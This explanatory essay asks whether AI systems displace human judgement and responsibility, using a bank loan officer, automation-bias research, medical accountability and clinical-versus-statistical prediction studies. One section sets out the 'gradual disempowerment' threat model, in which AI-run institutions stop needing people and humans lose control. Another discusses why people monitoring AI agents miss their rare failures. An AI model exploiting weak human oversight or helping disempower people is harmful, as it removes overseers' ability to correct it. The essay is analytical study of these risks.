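# Is AI displacing human judgement and responsibility, and does the way it is sold hide this?

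## Judgement, assistance and replacement

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that ordinarily requires human intelligence, such as reading a medical scan or drafting a contract. Companies sell it as help for professionals, as a substitute for them, and often as both at once. This has raised worries that people are handing over judgement and responsibility along with the work, and that the sales language makes the handover more likely or harder to see.

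Both worries turn on words that most people use loosely. Two offices can run the same software, with the same person signing the same forms, and in one of them the person decides while in the other she mostly doesn't. A loan officer at a bank makes the difference easier to see. She decides who gets a personal loan, and her name goes on every decision. Her bank buys an AI system and can set it up in four ways:

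- (a) She asks the system for facts missing from a file, such as an applicant's other debts, and decides by herself.
- (b) She reads the file and forms a view, and only then sees the system's recommendation to approve or refuse.
- (c) She sees the recommendation first, and signs 200 files in an eight-hour day. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each, if she takes no breaks.
- (d) The system approves and refuses on its own, and she sees only the files of applicants who appeal.

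### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction means using available information to generate missing information, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Judgement, in their narrow sense, means working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

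In their notation, a person chooses an action x. The payoff, u(x, θ), depends both on the action and on θ, the true state of the world, which she does not know. A prediction supplies a signal s, which sharpens the odds on θ, written F(θ | s). She then picks the x that gives the largest value of

∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s),

which is the average payoff, weighted by the odds. Textbook decision theory takes the payoff function u as known. Agrawal and colleagues ask how anyone comes to know it, and their answer is that somebody has to spend time and effort finding out. Their own example is card fraud. A bank that knew for certain whether a transaction was fraudulent would have no trouble deciding. A bank that is unsure also has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer, and how bad to let a thief through.

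Some invented numbers show how much the valuation of outcomes can matter to a loan decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $6,000. If p is the chance of default, approving pays on average when 1,000(1 − p) is greater than 6,000p, so the officer should approve whenever p is below one in seven, about 14%. If she also counts a $500 cost for turning away someone who would have repaid, such as the loss of a customer, the cut-off rises to 20%. She would then approve an applicant with a 17% chance of default, whom she would have refused under the first valuation, even though the prediction is the same.

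A system that outputs "refuse" instead of "17%" is applying a valuation as well as making a prediction, because its answer depends on a cut-off. A manager or an engineer at the software company may have chosen that cut-off, or it may be a default setting that nobody in particular chose. Agrawal and colleagues raise a similar point about radiology. A machine may report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but this doesn't settle whether to cut into the patient. They also leave open whether the radiologist or someone further along the chain should decide.

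In the 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues explicitly assume that only humans can do judgement, on the ground that an AI had no way to work out what people value. The chapter's division between machines that predict and people who judge is therefore no evidence that judgement is safe. By 2025 Agrawal was stating the assumption as fact, saying in an interview that only people can weigh values and trade-offs (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). But a present-day chatbot will weigh a missed cancer against a needless operation for anyone who asks. Whether or not it does this well, people can act on the answer, and if they do, they have handed over the valuing as well as the forecasting.

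Judgement is also not a single skill. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb used a related model and found that better prediction raises the returns to some types of judgement and lowers the returns to others. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they treat AI tools as substitutes for skill in carrying out a task and as possible complements to judgement, depending on the type of judgement.

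The ordinary sense of "judgement" is wider than the economists', and it is the one that matters for responsibility. Judgement in this sense is deciding what to believe or do in a particular case, including how much each possible outcome matters. A loan officer who looks at a gap in someone's employment and concludes that it was parental leave is judging, even though an economist would call that prediction. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026), a theoretical article on how managers decide, uses the word in much the same way, for an appraisal of what is happening, what matters and what action the situation warrants.

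### Four functions, and how far to automate each

Engineers faced the problem of dividing work between people and machines well before economists took up AI. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so the question of whether a job is automated has to be asked about each one.

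A well-known scale ranks computer involvement in decisions in ten steps. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 2 it lists all the options, at step 3 it narrows them to a few, and at step 4 it suggests one. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From step 7 upwards it acts before telling the person, and the steps differ only in what it tells them afterwards, which at step 10 is nothing.

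The four set-ups at the bank come out roughly like this:

| Set-up | Gathering facts | Analysing them | Deciding | Acting | Step for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Missing facts | Software, on request | Officer | Officer | Officer | 1 |
| (b) Own view first | Software | Officer and software, separately | Software suggests, officer approves | Software, after approval | 5 |
| (c) Recommendation first, 200 files a day | Software | Mostly software | Software suggests, officer approves | Software, after approval | 5 |
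| (d) Appeals only | Software | Software | Software | Software | 7 or 8 |

Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do rather than just taking over part of it. The officer in (c), for example, has stopped assessing applicants and started inspecting outputs. According to lecture slides from NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails. The slides suggest that making the system's workings visible to its operators could make failures less severe without giving up the benefits.

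The last column of the table puts set-ups (b) and (c) on the same step. In both, the software suggests one course and nothing happens until the officer approves, so a procurement document could describe them in identical words. But in (b) she already has an opinion to compare with the recommendation, while in (c) she has only 2.4 minutes to form one. The scale records who gives final approval, but not who controls what the decision is.

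### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper is about firms, where shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back when he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

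Their model makes this exact. A superior and a subordinate are looking for a project. The superior manages to learn what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If she learns, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If she doesn't learn but he does, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. She accepts his proposal, because αB beats doing nothing and choosing blind would be worse. Her expected payoff is

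E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is what the attention costs her. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e.

How much attention will she pay? She stops at the point where a little more of it costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − α·e)·B = g′(E).

Now put the bank's software in the subordinate's place. It has a recommendation for every file, so e is 1, and the left-hand side shrinks to (1 − α)·B. If following the software blindly gets the officer 95% of what careful work would get her, only 5% of B is left as a reward for looking. At 99% it is 1%. The better the software, the weaker her reason to check it, and laziness doesn't come into it anywhere. (By the same token, the better the software, the less harm she does by not checking, at least on average. A good part of the argument over AI at work is about whether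 "on average" is good enough.)

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority downwards while formal authority stays where it was. One is overload, where a superior oversees many subordinates. The burden of her attention depends on the total she gives, so with everything else held fixed, ten times as many files means a tenth of the chance that she is properly informed about any one of them. Another is urgency. The less time there is before a decision loses its value, the more cursory the investigation, and a superior who trusts the subordinate enough will approve without looking at all. Set-up (c) imposes both conditions.

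In the model, some overload is good for a firm, because a subordinate who expects the boss not to interfere works harder to find good projects. The analogy with the bank fails here, because a loan-scoring system has no initiative to encourage. The bank's only benefit from overloading the officer is that the officer's salary is spread over more files.

In assistance, AI supplies information or drafts and a person still makes the decision. In replacement, the AI's output settles the decision, whether or not a person signs it. When a person signs a decision the AI has settled, they keep formal authority, but real authority moves to the machine and to whoever built it and set its cut-offs. Set-up (a) is clearly assistance. Set-up (c) is formally assistance but close to replacement in practice, and (d) is replacement for every applicant who does not appeal.

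### Why (c) is close to replacement, and what would change that

"Close to" needs some defence, since 2.4 minutes is only an average. The officer could spend one minute on each of 180 easy files, which takes three hours, and use the other five hours to give the remaining 20 files 15 minutes each. That might be enough time to do everything she did before the software arrived. She keeps some real authority if she picks the 20 herself from a one-minute look. If the software picks them, it determines which cases she can consider carefully, and its output decides the cases it wrongly treats as easy.

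Deliberately letting a recommendation stand also differs from rubber-stamping it. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who know enough to overrule their subordinates but choose not to in small matters, so that the subordinates keep their initiative. Similarly, a loan officer uses her authority when she sees that she would have set slightly different terms but accepts the recommendation because the difference is trivial. If she signs because she cannot judge the terms, she has not used her authority, although her signature looks the same.

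An outsider can't reliably tell whether software is assisting or replacing an officer's judgement by counting how often she overrules it. Aghion and Tirole suggest such a count for superiors and their subordinates, but warn that it misleads if subordinates hold back proposals they expect to lose. With software, it misleads because most recommendations may be right, so even a careful officer rarely overrules them. Suppose 10 of the day's 200 recommendations are wrong. An officer who catches eight of them, and overturns nothing else, agrees with the software 96% of the time, while an officer who catches none agrees 100% of the time. A bank that watches only the agreement rate will see little difference between them, though only the first is doing the job. The bank needs to measure how often officers overrule the recommendations that are wrong, which requires an independent way of knowing which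 those are.

Hill argues that authorisation is "more than obtaining a signature" and requires that the person signing has access to the relevant uncertainty and a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. He is particularly interested in how that uncertainty gets lost. An analysis may favour one option with moderate confidence, on condition that demand holds up, and after a summary or two be reported as a finding that this option is best, without anyone having made a mistake. In the loan office, "likely to repay if the new job lasts, based on three months of payslips" could reach the officer as a green box marked "approve", and she can't question a condition she has never seen. Hill's article is theory, without data, and he notes that human organisations lost qualifications in this way long before AI. He also allows that a distant committee can be well placed to decide if it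 has reliable summaries, independent checks and the power to commission more work. By that standard, (c) fails if its speed is combined with a bare recommendation and no practical way to send a file back, but not because of speed alone.

Set-up (d) also has a counterpart in Aghion and Tirole, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior can step in afterwards, but doing so is burdensome, so she does it only when the damage is large. Politicians can remove a president by impeachment, for example, but they don't impeach over every decision they dislike. The loan version is weaker because applicants, not the officer, choose which decisions she reviews, and only refused applicants have any reason to appeal. She can correct wrongful refusals, but she doesn't see the loans that should have been refused until borrowers default.

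### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Whether a person keeps real authority depends partly on how she treats AI advice. Trust is an attitude towards the advice, and reliance is the act of following it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI, explains that the two often do not match. An officer may think poorly of the software and follow it anyway because her daily target leaves her no choice. A survey of her trust would then reveal little about what happens to applicants.

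Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis, following earlier work, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Someone who always followed a very accurate system would get good results but wouldn't meet this definition, because they would be complying without judging whether the advice was correct.

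These terms apply only when the advice can be right or wrong. A prediction that an applicant will repay can be checked later, at least for the loans the bank makes. The terms fit less well for the applicant with the 17% risk, because "refuse" is correct under one valuation and mistaken under another. Experiments on reliance need known correct answers, so they mostly measure the predictive side of judgement.

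They also tend to resemble (b) more than (c). Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 had people go through the task in sequence, typically giving their own answer before seeing the advice, and only four presented the advice together with the case (some did both). Researchers have good reason to prefer the sequence, because if the officer answers first, they can see whether the advice changed her mind. If she sees the recommendation from the start, her agreement might be deference or might be what she would have thought anyway. But the sequence that makes over-reliance easiest to measure also makes people think before they see the advice.

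Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when an officer approves an application because the software recommends it, even though the payslips in the file are obviously forged. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when the officer never opens the payslips because no fraud alert appeared. Errors of omission are harder to catch because they leave no bad recommendation on record.

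Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. The officer in (c) may have no bias. If she has 2.4 minutes and the software is usually right, the authority model predicts that a sensible person would sign. Training her to be more sceptical might help with a bias, but it will not give her more time.

### The remaining terms

A human check is a person's review of AI output before it takes effect. Set-ups (b) and (c) include one, but (d) does not, because the appeal comes after the refusal. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. A person can remain accountable for a decision while control over it shifts elsewhere. The officer in (c), for example, still has her name on 200 decisions a day. What the law requires of someone in her post is a separate question.

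Deskilling is the loss, or the failure to develop, of an ability that AI now exercises. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, use it to draw their version of the contrast between assistance and replacement. AI amplifies a person's thinking when the pair does better than either would alone and the person's unaided ability holds steady or improves. It has become delegation when that ability declines, which they propose to measure by testing people periodically with the AI switched off. If an officer working alone gets 80% of files right, the software 88% and the two together 86%, the officer does better with the software, but this is not amplification because the software does better alone. They have tested their measures only in a stylised computer simulation so far, so the framework offers useful definitions but no evidence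 about real workers. It also concerns performance and skill, whereas the definition of replacement concerns control, so an officer could keep all her skills and still not be the one deciding.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. At the bank, an agent might request the missing payslips, run the credit check, write the offer and send it. An AI employee is an AI agent to which an organisation gives a role, and often a name, a title or a place on the organisation chart. The label doesn't determine who holds real authority. An AI employee that only fetches documents is assisting the staff. If everybody signs whatever a system recommends, it is not assisting them, even if it is called an assistant.

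These words are meant neutrally, since replacement can be an excellent idea, as it is for spam filters, and assistance can be a waste of time. In the podcast episode *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb and his hosts resist the idea that augmenting people is good and automating their work is bad. But his 2018 model with Agrawal and Gans implies that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them.

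People who accept these definitions still hold three different views. The first is that displacement is real, and that people are giving up judgement to AI in arrangements like (c) while remaining responsible for decisions they no longer control. The second is that delegation is mostly a gain, because AI systems often decide as well as people or better, and free them for work where their judgement matters more. The third is that the main danger comes from how AI is sold, because companies that describe replacement as assistance, or weak tools as capable colleagues, lead people to hand over decisions they would otherwise have kept.

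## The case that AI is displacing human judgement

People who think displacement is real expect many offices to end up in set-up (c), where the loan officer signs 200 recommendations a day, even if they start in (b), where she forms her own view first. Nobody has to plan this. The argument has five steps:

1. AI output is fluent and usually right.
2. Checking it costs time. To find a wrong dose in a drafted prescription, a doctor has to go back to the patient's records, and that uses up much of the time the draft saved.
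3. People therefore check less. Most of the checks they skip would have found nothing, so skipping them seems harmless.
4. Their name stays on the decision, and with it the blame if something goes wrong.
5. Nobody chose to hand the decision over. A manager bought software to save typing, and staff who finished early got more cases. At no point did anyone ask whether the software should decide.

The conclusion is that people end up answering for decisions they no longer make.

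Some of the plainest statements of these steps come from medicine. Two opinion pieces on the medical website KevinMD share the main title *AI in clinical documentation* (2026). The later one, about automation bias, blames click fatigue, lack of time and "the gravitational pull toward accepting whatever the screen suggests" for errors that are "not dramatic, not obvious, but infinitely scalable". The earlier one, about liability, describes accountability as "transferring quietly" and says that clicking "sign" is not authorship. Neither piece offers measurements.

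A hypothetical example shows how the first three steps fit together. A doctor receives 30 AI-drafted notes a day and needs four minutes to check each one properly, or two hours in total. If one note in 50 contains a serious error, she finds about three errors in a five-day week, one for every 200 minutes of checking. Then an update cuts the error rate to one in 500. She now finds one error for every 33 hours or so of checking, and would be unlikely to keep checking every note properly.

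If she stops checking, about one serious error gets through every three weeks. That is worse than the old software with careful checks, when no errors got through, but much better than the old software without checks. As with the bank's software, having less reason to check doesn't necessarily make results worse on average.

She could compromise by checking only the doubtful notes, but those are hard to pick out because a wrong sentence in an AI draft usually reads as smoothly as a right one. A tired colleague's mistakes often come with other signs of haste, such as gaps and abbreviations.

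### Why a person who watches a reliable machine misses its errors

Even if the doctor did keep looking, she might still miss the errors, for reasons engineers have known about for decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

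According to experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

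Bainbridge considers a second problem more serious. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check the computer's work, which she calls "an impossible task". The computer considers more factors, and works faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should win when the two disagree.

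Taking over is no easier. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching lacks that feel and has to act quickly on very little information. Skills also fade without use, and the operator needs them most when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

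How much of this carries over to office work depends on the job. The half-hour limit applies to watching a screen where almost nothing happens, whereas a loan officer gets a new file every 2.4 minutes, although errors may be just as rare. Monitoring AI agents that work for hours by themselves is a closer match. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's essay, applies Bainbridge's paper to offices where agents do the work and a person monitors them. Her point about checking a superior decision-maker applies to both the loan officer and the person monitoring agents. It may be stronger today, because nobody has a list of rules to check much of a modern AI system's work against. The computer in 1983 did have rules, even though its operator couldn't check whether it was following them.

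To reduce the problem, Bainbridge suggested regular periods of manual control, practice on simulators, and computers that make decisions using methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even when this is less efficient. She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but a wrong dose in a fluent AI draft is easy to miss.

### What doctors say must stay human

The case so far concerns errors, but physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argue that the worry would remain even if AI made few errors. They published a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that they accept AI can already match or beat doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records, but their claim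 is about what comes after the diagnosis.

An 84-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat. The guideline recommends a blood thinner to lower her risk of a stroke, but she lives alone, falls often and could bleed badly, and she most wants to stay in her own home. Parsons and Rodman argue that choices like this have no single correct answer. Guidelines and trials are skewed towards the kinds of patient that researchers studied, and real patients often have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. Departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, they write, but "someone must answer for that deviation".

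They conclude that the doctor's lasting role is accountability, which for them means continuing to reason about the decision and having a stake in how it turns out. The loan officer in (c) has a stake, since her name is on the file, but she has mostly stopped reasoning about it. An AI system might reason well, but it has "nothing to lose", as Parsons and Rodman put it.

One of the two claims here is that having a stake in the outcome improves the decision. Parsons and Rodman say that a doctor who must answer for the result weighs the options differently, and that one who expects to see the patient again thinks about how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. That is plausible, but a stake can also distort judgement. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a biopsy the patient doesn't need, because following the software's warning is easier to defend than overruling it.

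The other claim is that somebody must answer for the outcome, however good the decision was, so greater accuracy doesn't weaken it. But it doesn't follow that the doctor must be the one to answer. A hospital or a software company could answer by paying compensation, though neither would have sat with the patient and discussed the decision.

Medical organisations have taken similar positions. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) covers the American Medical Association's list of responsibilities it considers fundamental to the profession. The American College of Physicians, according to epocrates, wants autonomous AI to be rare and confined to simple, low-risk decisions, with a clinician always available to step in. Professional bodies have an obvious interest in concluding that their members are irreplaceable, so their agreement is weak evidence.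 They also argue for what should stay human without showing that AI is displacing it.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from single decisions to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. They consider this second influence easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

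A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' work, and on citizens to serve as soldiers and officials, has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, even if its rulers don't care about them. If its money came mainly from taxes on AI profits, and AI did the administration, most of that reason would be gone. Citizens might still be able to vote, but the state would have less to lose by ignoring them.

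Competition drives the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that let AI decide. A bank that gives its officers 15 minutes for each file has higher costs than a bank that employs no officers. Voters could demand laws to protect human work, but the companies that profit from replacing it would have more and more money to spend on influencing both the laws and the voters. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say over where society is going. In the worse one, they can no longer get basic necessities, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. They think making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because the problem is the incentives of institutions.

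More time per file would ease the loan officer's problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a much broader one, in which everyone involved could pay full attention and still have good reasons to hand the next decision to AI.

It is also a much more speculative argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. People would not necessarily lose power just because AI kept improving. States already support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on their children and neighbours, and that states need most people's willing cooperation even to collect taxes. The disagreement depends on whether support for people would outlast the need for them,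 and history has no clear case of a society that needed almost nobody.

### Where experts rank the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. All the experts also picked the three risks from the full list that concerned them most.

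Two of the 24 come close to displacement:

- "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers people who treat AI as human, trust it or rely on it in ways that make them emotionally or materially dependent, or that give them inappropriate expectations of it. It includes harm from using AI wrongly in a critical situation such as a medical emergency. This is much broader than accepting wrong advice, since it takes in attachment to a chatbot.
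- "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, and AI decisions that reduce human control. People might end up feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life, or "cognitively enfeebled". This is nearer to what the five steps describe.

Over-reliance came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Loss of agency was outside the top five on both lists. Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often as a top concern, at 26.8%. That risk also tied with dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers for the highest severity score.

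Specialists in AI risk do not, as a group, rank displacement near the top. This may be partly because the severity scale measures deaths, financial losses, damage to rights and similar harms, so a doctor who signs without thinking doesn't count until somebody gets hurt. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale's thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Displacement is also split across categories. Centralisation of power came fourth by severity and second among the concerns, and Saeri and colleagues cite the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* when they discuss why that risk would be hard to reduce. But they defined it as power concentrating in certain groups, which could happen without humans losing any judgement to machines.

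The experts gave all 24 risks, including the lowest-ranked, at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. These estimates are probably too high, because people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

### What would count against the view

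Step 3 would be wrong if people kept catching bad output as the software improved and their workloads grew. Experiments have measured how often people accept wrong advice. Step 2 would be weaker if checking became much faster. If each line of a drafted note were linked to the moment in the consultation it came from, a four-minute check might take 20 seconds. Even at one error in 500 notes, the doctor would then find an error every three hours of checking instead of every 33.

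Step 4 depends on who carries the blame. If courts and employers placed it on whoever controls the decision, the person who signs would no longer be a "moral crumple zone", some scholars' term for someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. Step 5 fails wherever an organisation tests a system against its own staff, chooses openly which decisions to give it, and names who will answer for them, because the organisation has then made a choice, even if a bad one.

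Bainbridge's argument would be weaker if people who only monitor AI caught its rare failures as often as people who still do the work themselves. The effect of AI use on skill also matters, because monitors who have lost the skill have little ability to check the AI's work.

AI could displace human judgement and still produce good results. If AI chose the treatment and patients did better, judgement would still have moved from people to AI, and the dispute would be about whether the better results justified the change.

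*Gradual Disempowerment* is the hardest part of the case to test. It would look weaker if companies that keep people in charge competed successfully with companies that don't, or if governments that came to depend on AI for revenue went on expanding services and rights. Either would take years to observe, and because the predicted change is slow, a lack of visible harm so far is little evidence either way. Kulveit and colleagues call for attempts to estimate how far disempowerment has gone, and without such estimates their argument would be as hard to disprove as to prove.

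## The case that handing judgement to AI is mostly a gain

People who think delegation is mostly a gain can accept much of the story about the loan office, including that people check less as software improves and that the software ends up making more of the decisions. They deny that this is a loss. Human judgement is often poor, careful checking takes time and money, and a borrower or a patient may care more about getting the right decision than about having a person make it.

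### Formulas against experts

The evidence that human judgement is often poor goes back almost a century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a method for predicting which Illinois prisoners would reoffend on parole. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every factor in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's method at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and that they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

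When the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical rule. The rule did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after a later correction turned the experts' one apparent win into a draw. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical rules about 10% more accurate on average. In Grove and Meehl's count of 136 studies, 64 favoured the rule, 64 were roughly level and eight favoured the expert. They looked for a field where experts excel but found nothing that the eight had in common. The experts' experience made little difference. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the rule, and they did relatively worse when this extra information included an interview.

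Why would adding up points beat a trained psychiatrist? Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that it follows almost by definition from how researchers keep score. Take all the loan applicants whose files look the same, and let q be the fraction who default. Someone predicts a chance of default p for each of them. A common way to score this, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the prediction and what happened, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The average penalty is

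q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Nobody can reduce the first term without information from outside the file. The second is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction is the default rate in the group. If that rate is 10%, a rule that predicts 10% has a penalty of 0.09, and an officer who instinctively predicts 30% has a penalty of 0.13. The rule's estimate of q comes from past cases, but so does the officer's, and she has seen fewer of them and remembers some better than others.

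One objection is that the officer may notice something the file leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that people spot such things. He proposed counting how often they are right when they say a case is different, and ignoring them if they do worse than the table. In his words, "always the actuary will have the final word". A bank could apply this test by recording every case in which an officer wanted to override the software, and later comparing the results.

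As Recht points out, Meehl's finding covers questions with a short list of possible answers, machine-readable data, and success measured on average. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. Machines can now read far more than in 1954, including a doctor's written notes, so more decisions meet Meehl's conditions. But the formulas that outperformed experts mostly came from records of similar cases with known outcomes, and a chatbot that gives an opinion on a loan may not be based on such records. The 136 studies are strong evidence against trusting expert intuition by default, but weaker evidence for any particular AI product, which needs its own comparison with the people it would replace.

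### When people refuse good advice

If a system predicts better than a person, relying on it too little leads to more mistakes. Suppose the loan software judges 88% of files correctly and the officer, working alone, judges 80% correctly. If she ignores the software, she makes 16 more mistakes in a day of 200 files than if she followed it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed how easily people make this choice. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and predicted how real students had done compared with their classmates. First, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw its errors, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles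 of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own earned $1.38.

People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model beat the human, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. This also happened when people predicted how US states ranked for airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but mostly kept their confidence in the human after seeing larger ones. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

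Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them advice (163 pounds, one pound off) and let them guess again. Half read that the advice came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average of other people's guesses. On average, people moved 30% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from people and 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm. The pattern was similar when people predicted song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to guess the attraction result, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

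The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments differed. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with other advisers, and their participants had not seen it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked participants to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement after they had seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms was weaker when people could use their own estimate instead. It was weaker, too, among national security professionals who make forecasts for a living, and they were less accurate as a result.

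A loan officer resembles those professionals because she has views of her own and remembers the software's worst mistakes. So there is no general rule that people defer to machines, and AI could displace human judgement even while many people resist its advice. In the weight experiment, even the participants who relied most on the advice relied on it too little, since they moved only 45% of the way towards a nearly perfect answer.

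Attitudes also vary with the task. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings that people split about evenly when simply choosing between a human and an algorithm, and that many, though not all, move towards the algorithm when they learn something about it. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions and hesitated to use them for tasks that seem subjective. If the algorithm is better at a medical prediction, that preference can harm patients. When Grove and Meehl recommended changes in practice, they wrote of "unethical behavior on the part of many clinicians".

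### Deference is nothing new

People have always left decisions to those who know more. Passengers don't check the pilot's fuel calculation, and few patients could second-guess an anaesthetist. A person who insisted on judging everything for herself would judge most things badly. So deferring to a machine is not a loss in itself, and what matters is whether the machine is reliable enough. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout call it a golden rule that, given the same evidence, statistical rules predict people's behaviour at least as reliably as experts, and usually more so. One of their examples, from outside social prediction, is a formula that forecast the auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than wine tasters could.

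Deferring to AI can also give people more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. A father in Singapore had known nothing about support services for his autistic son. After using AI, he felt able to ask clinicians the right questions and test their expertise.

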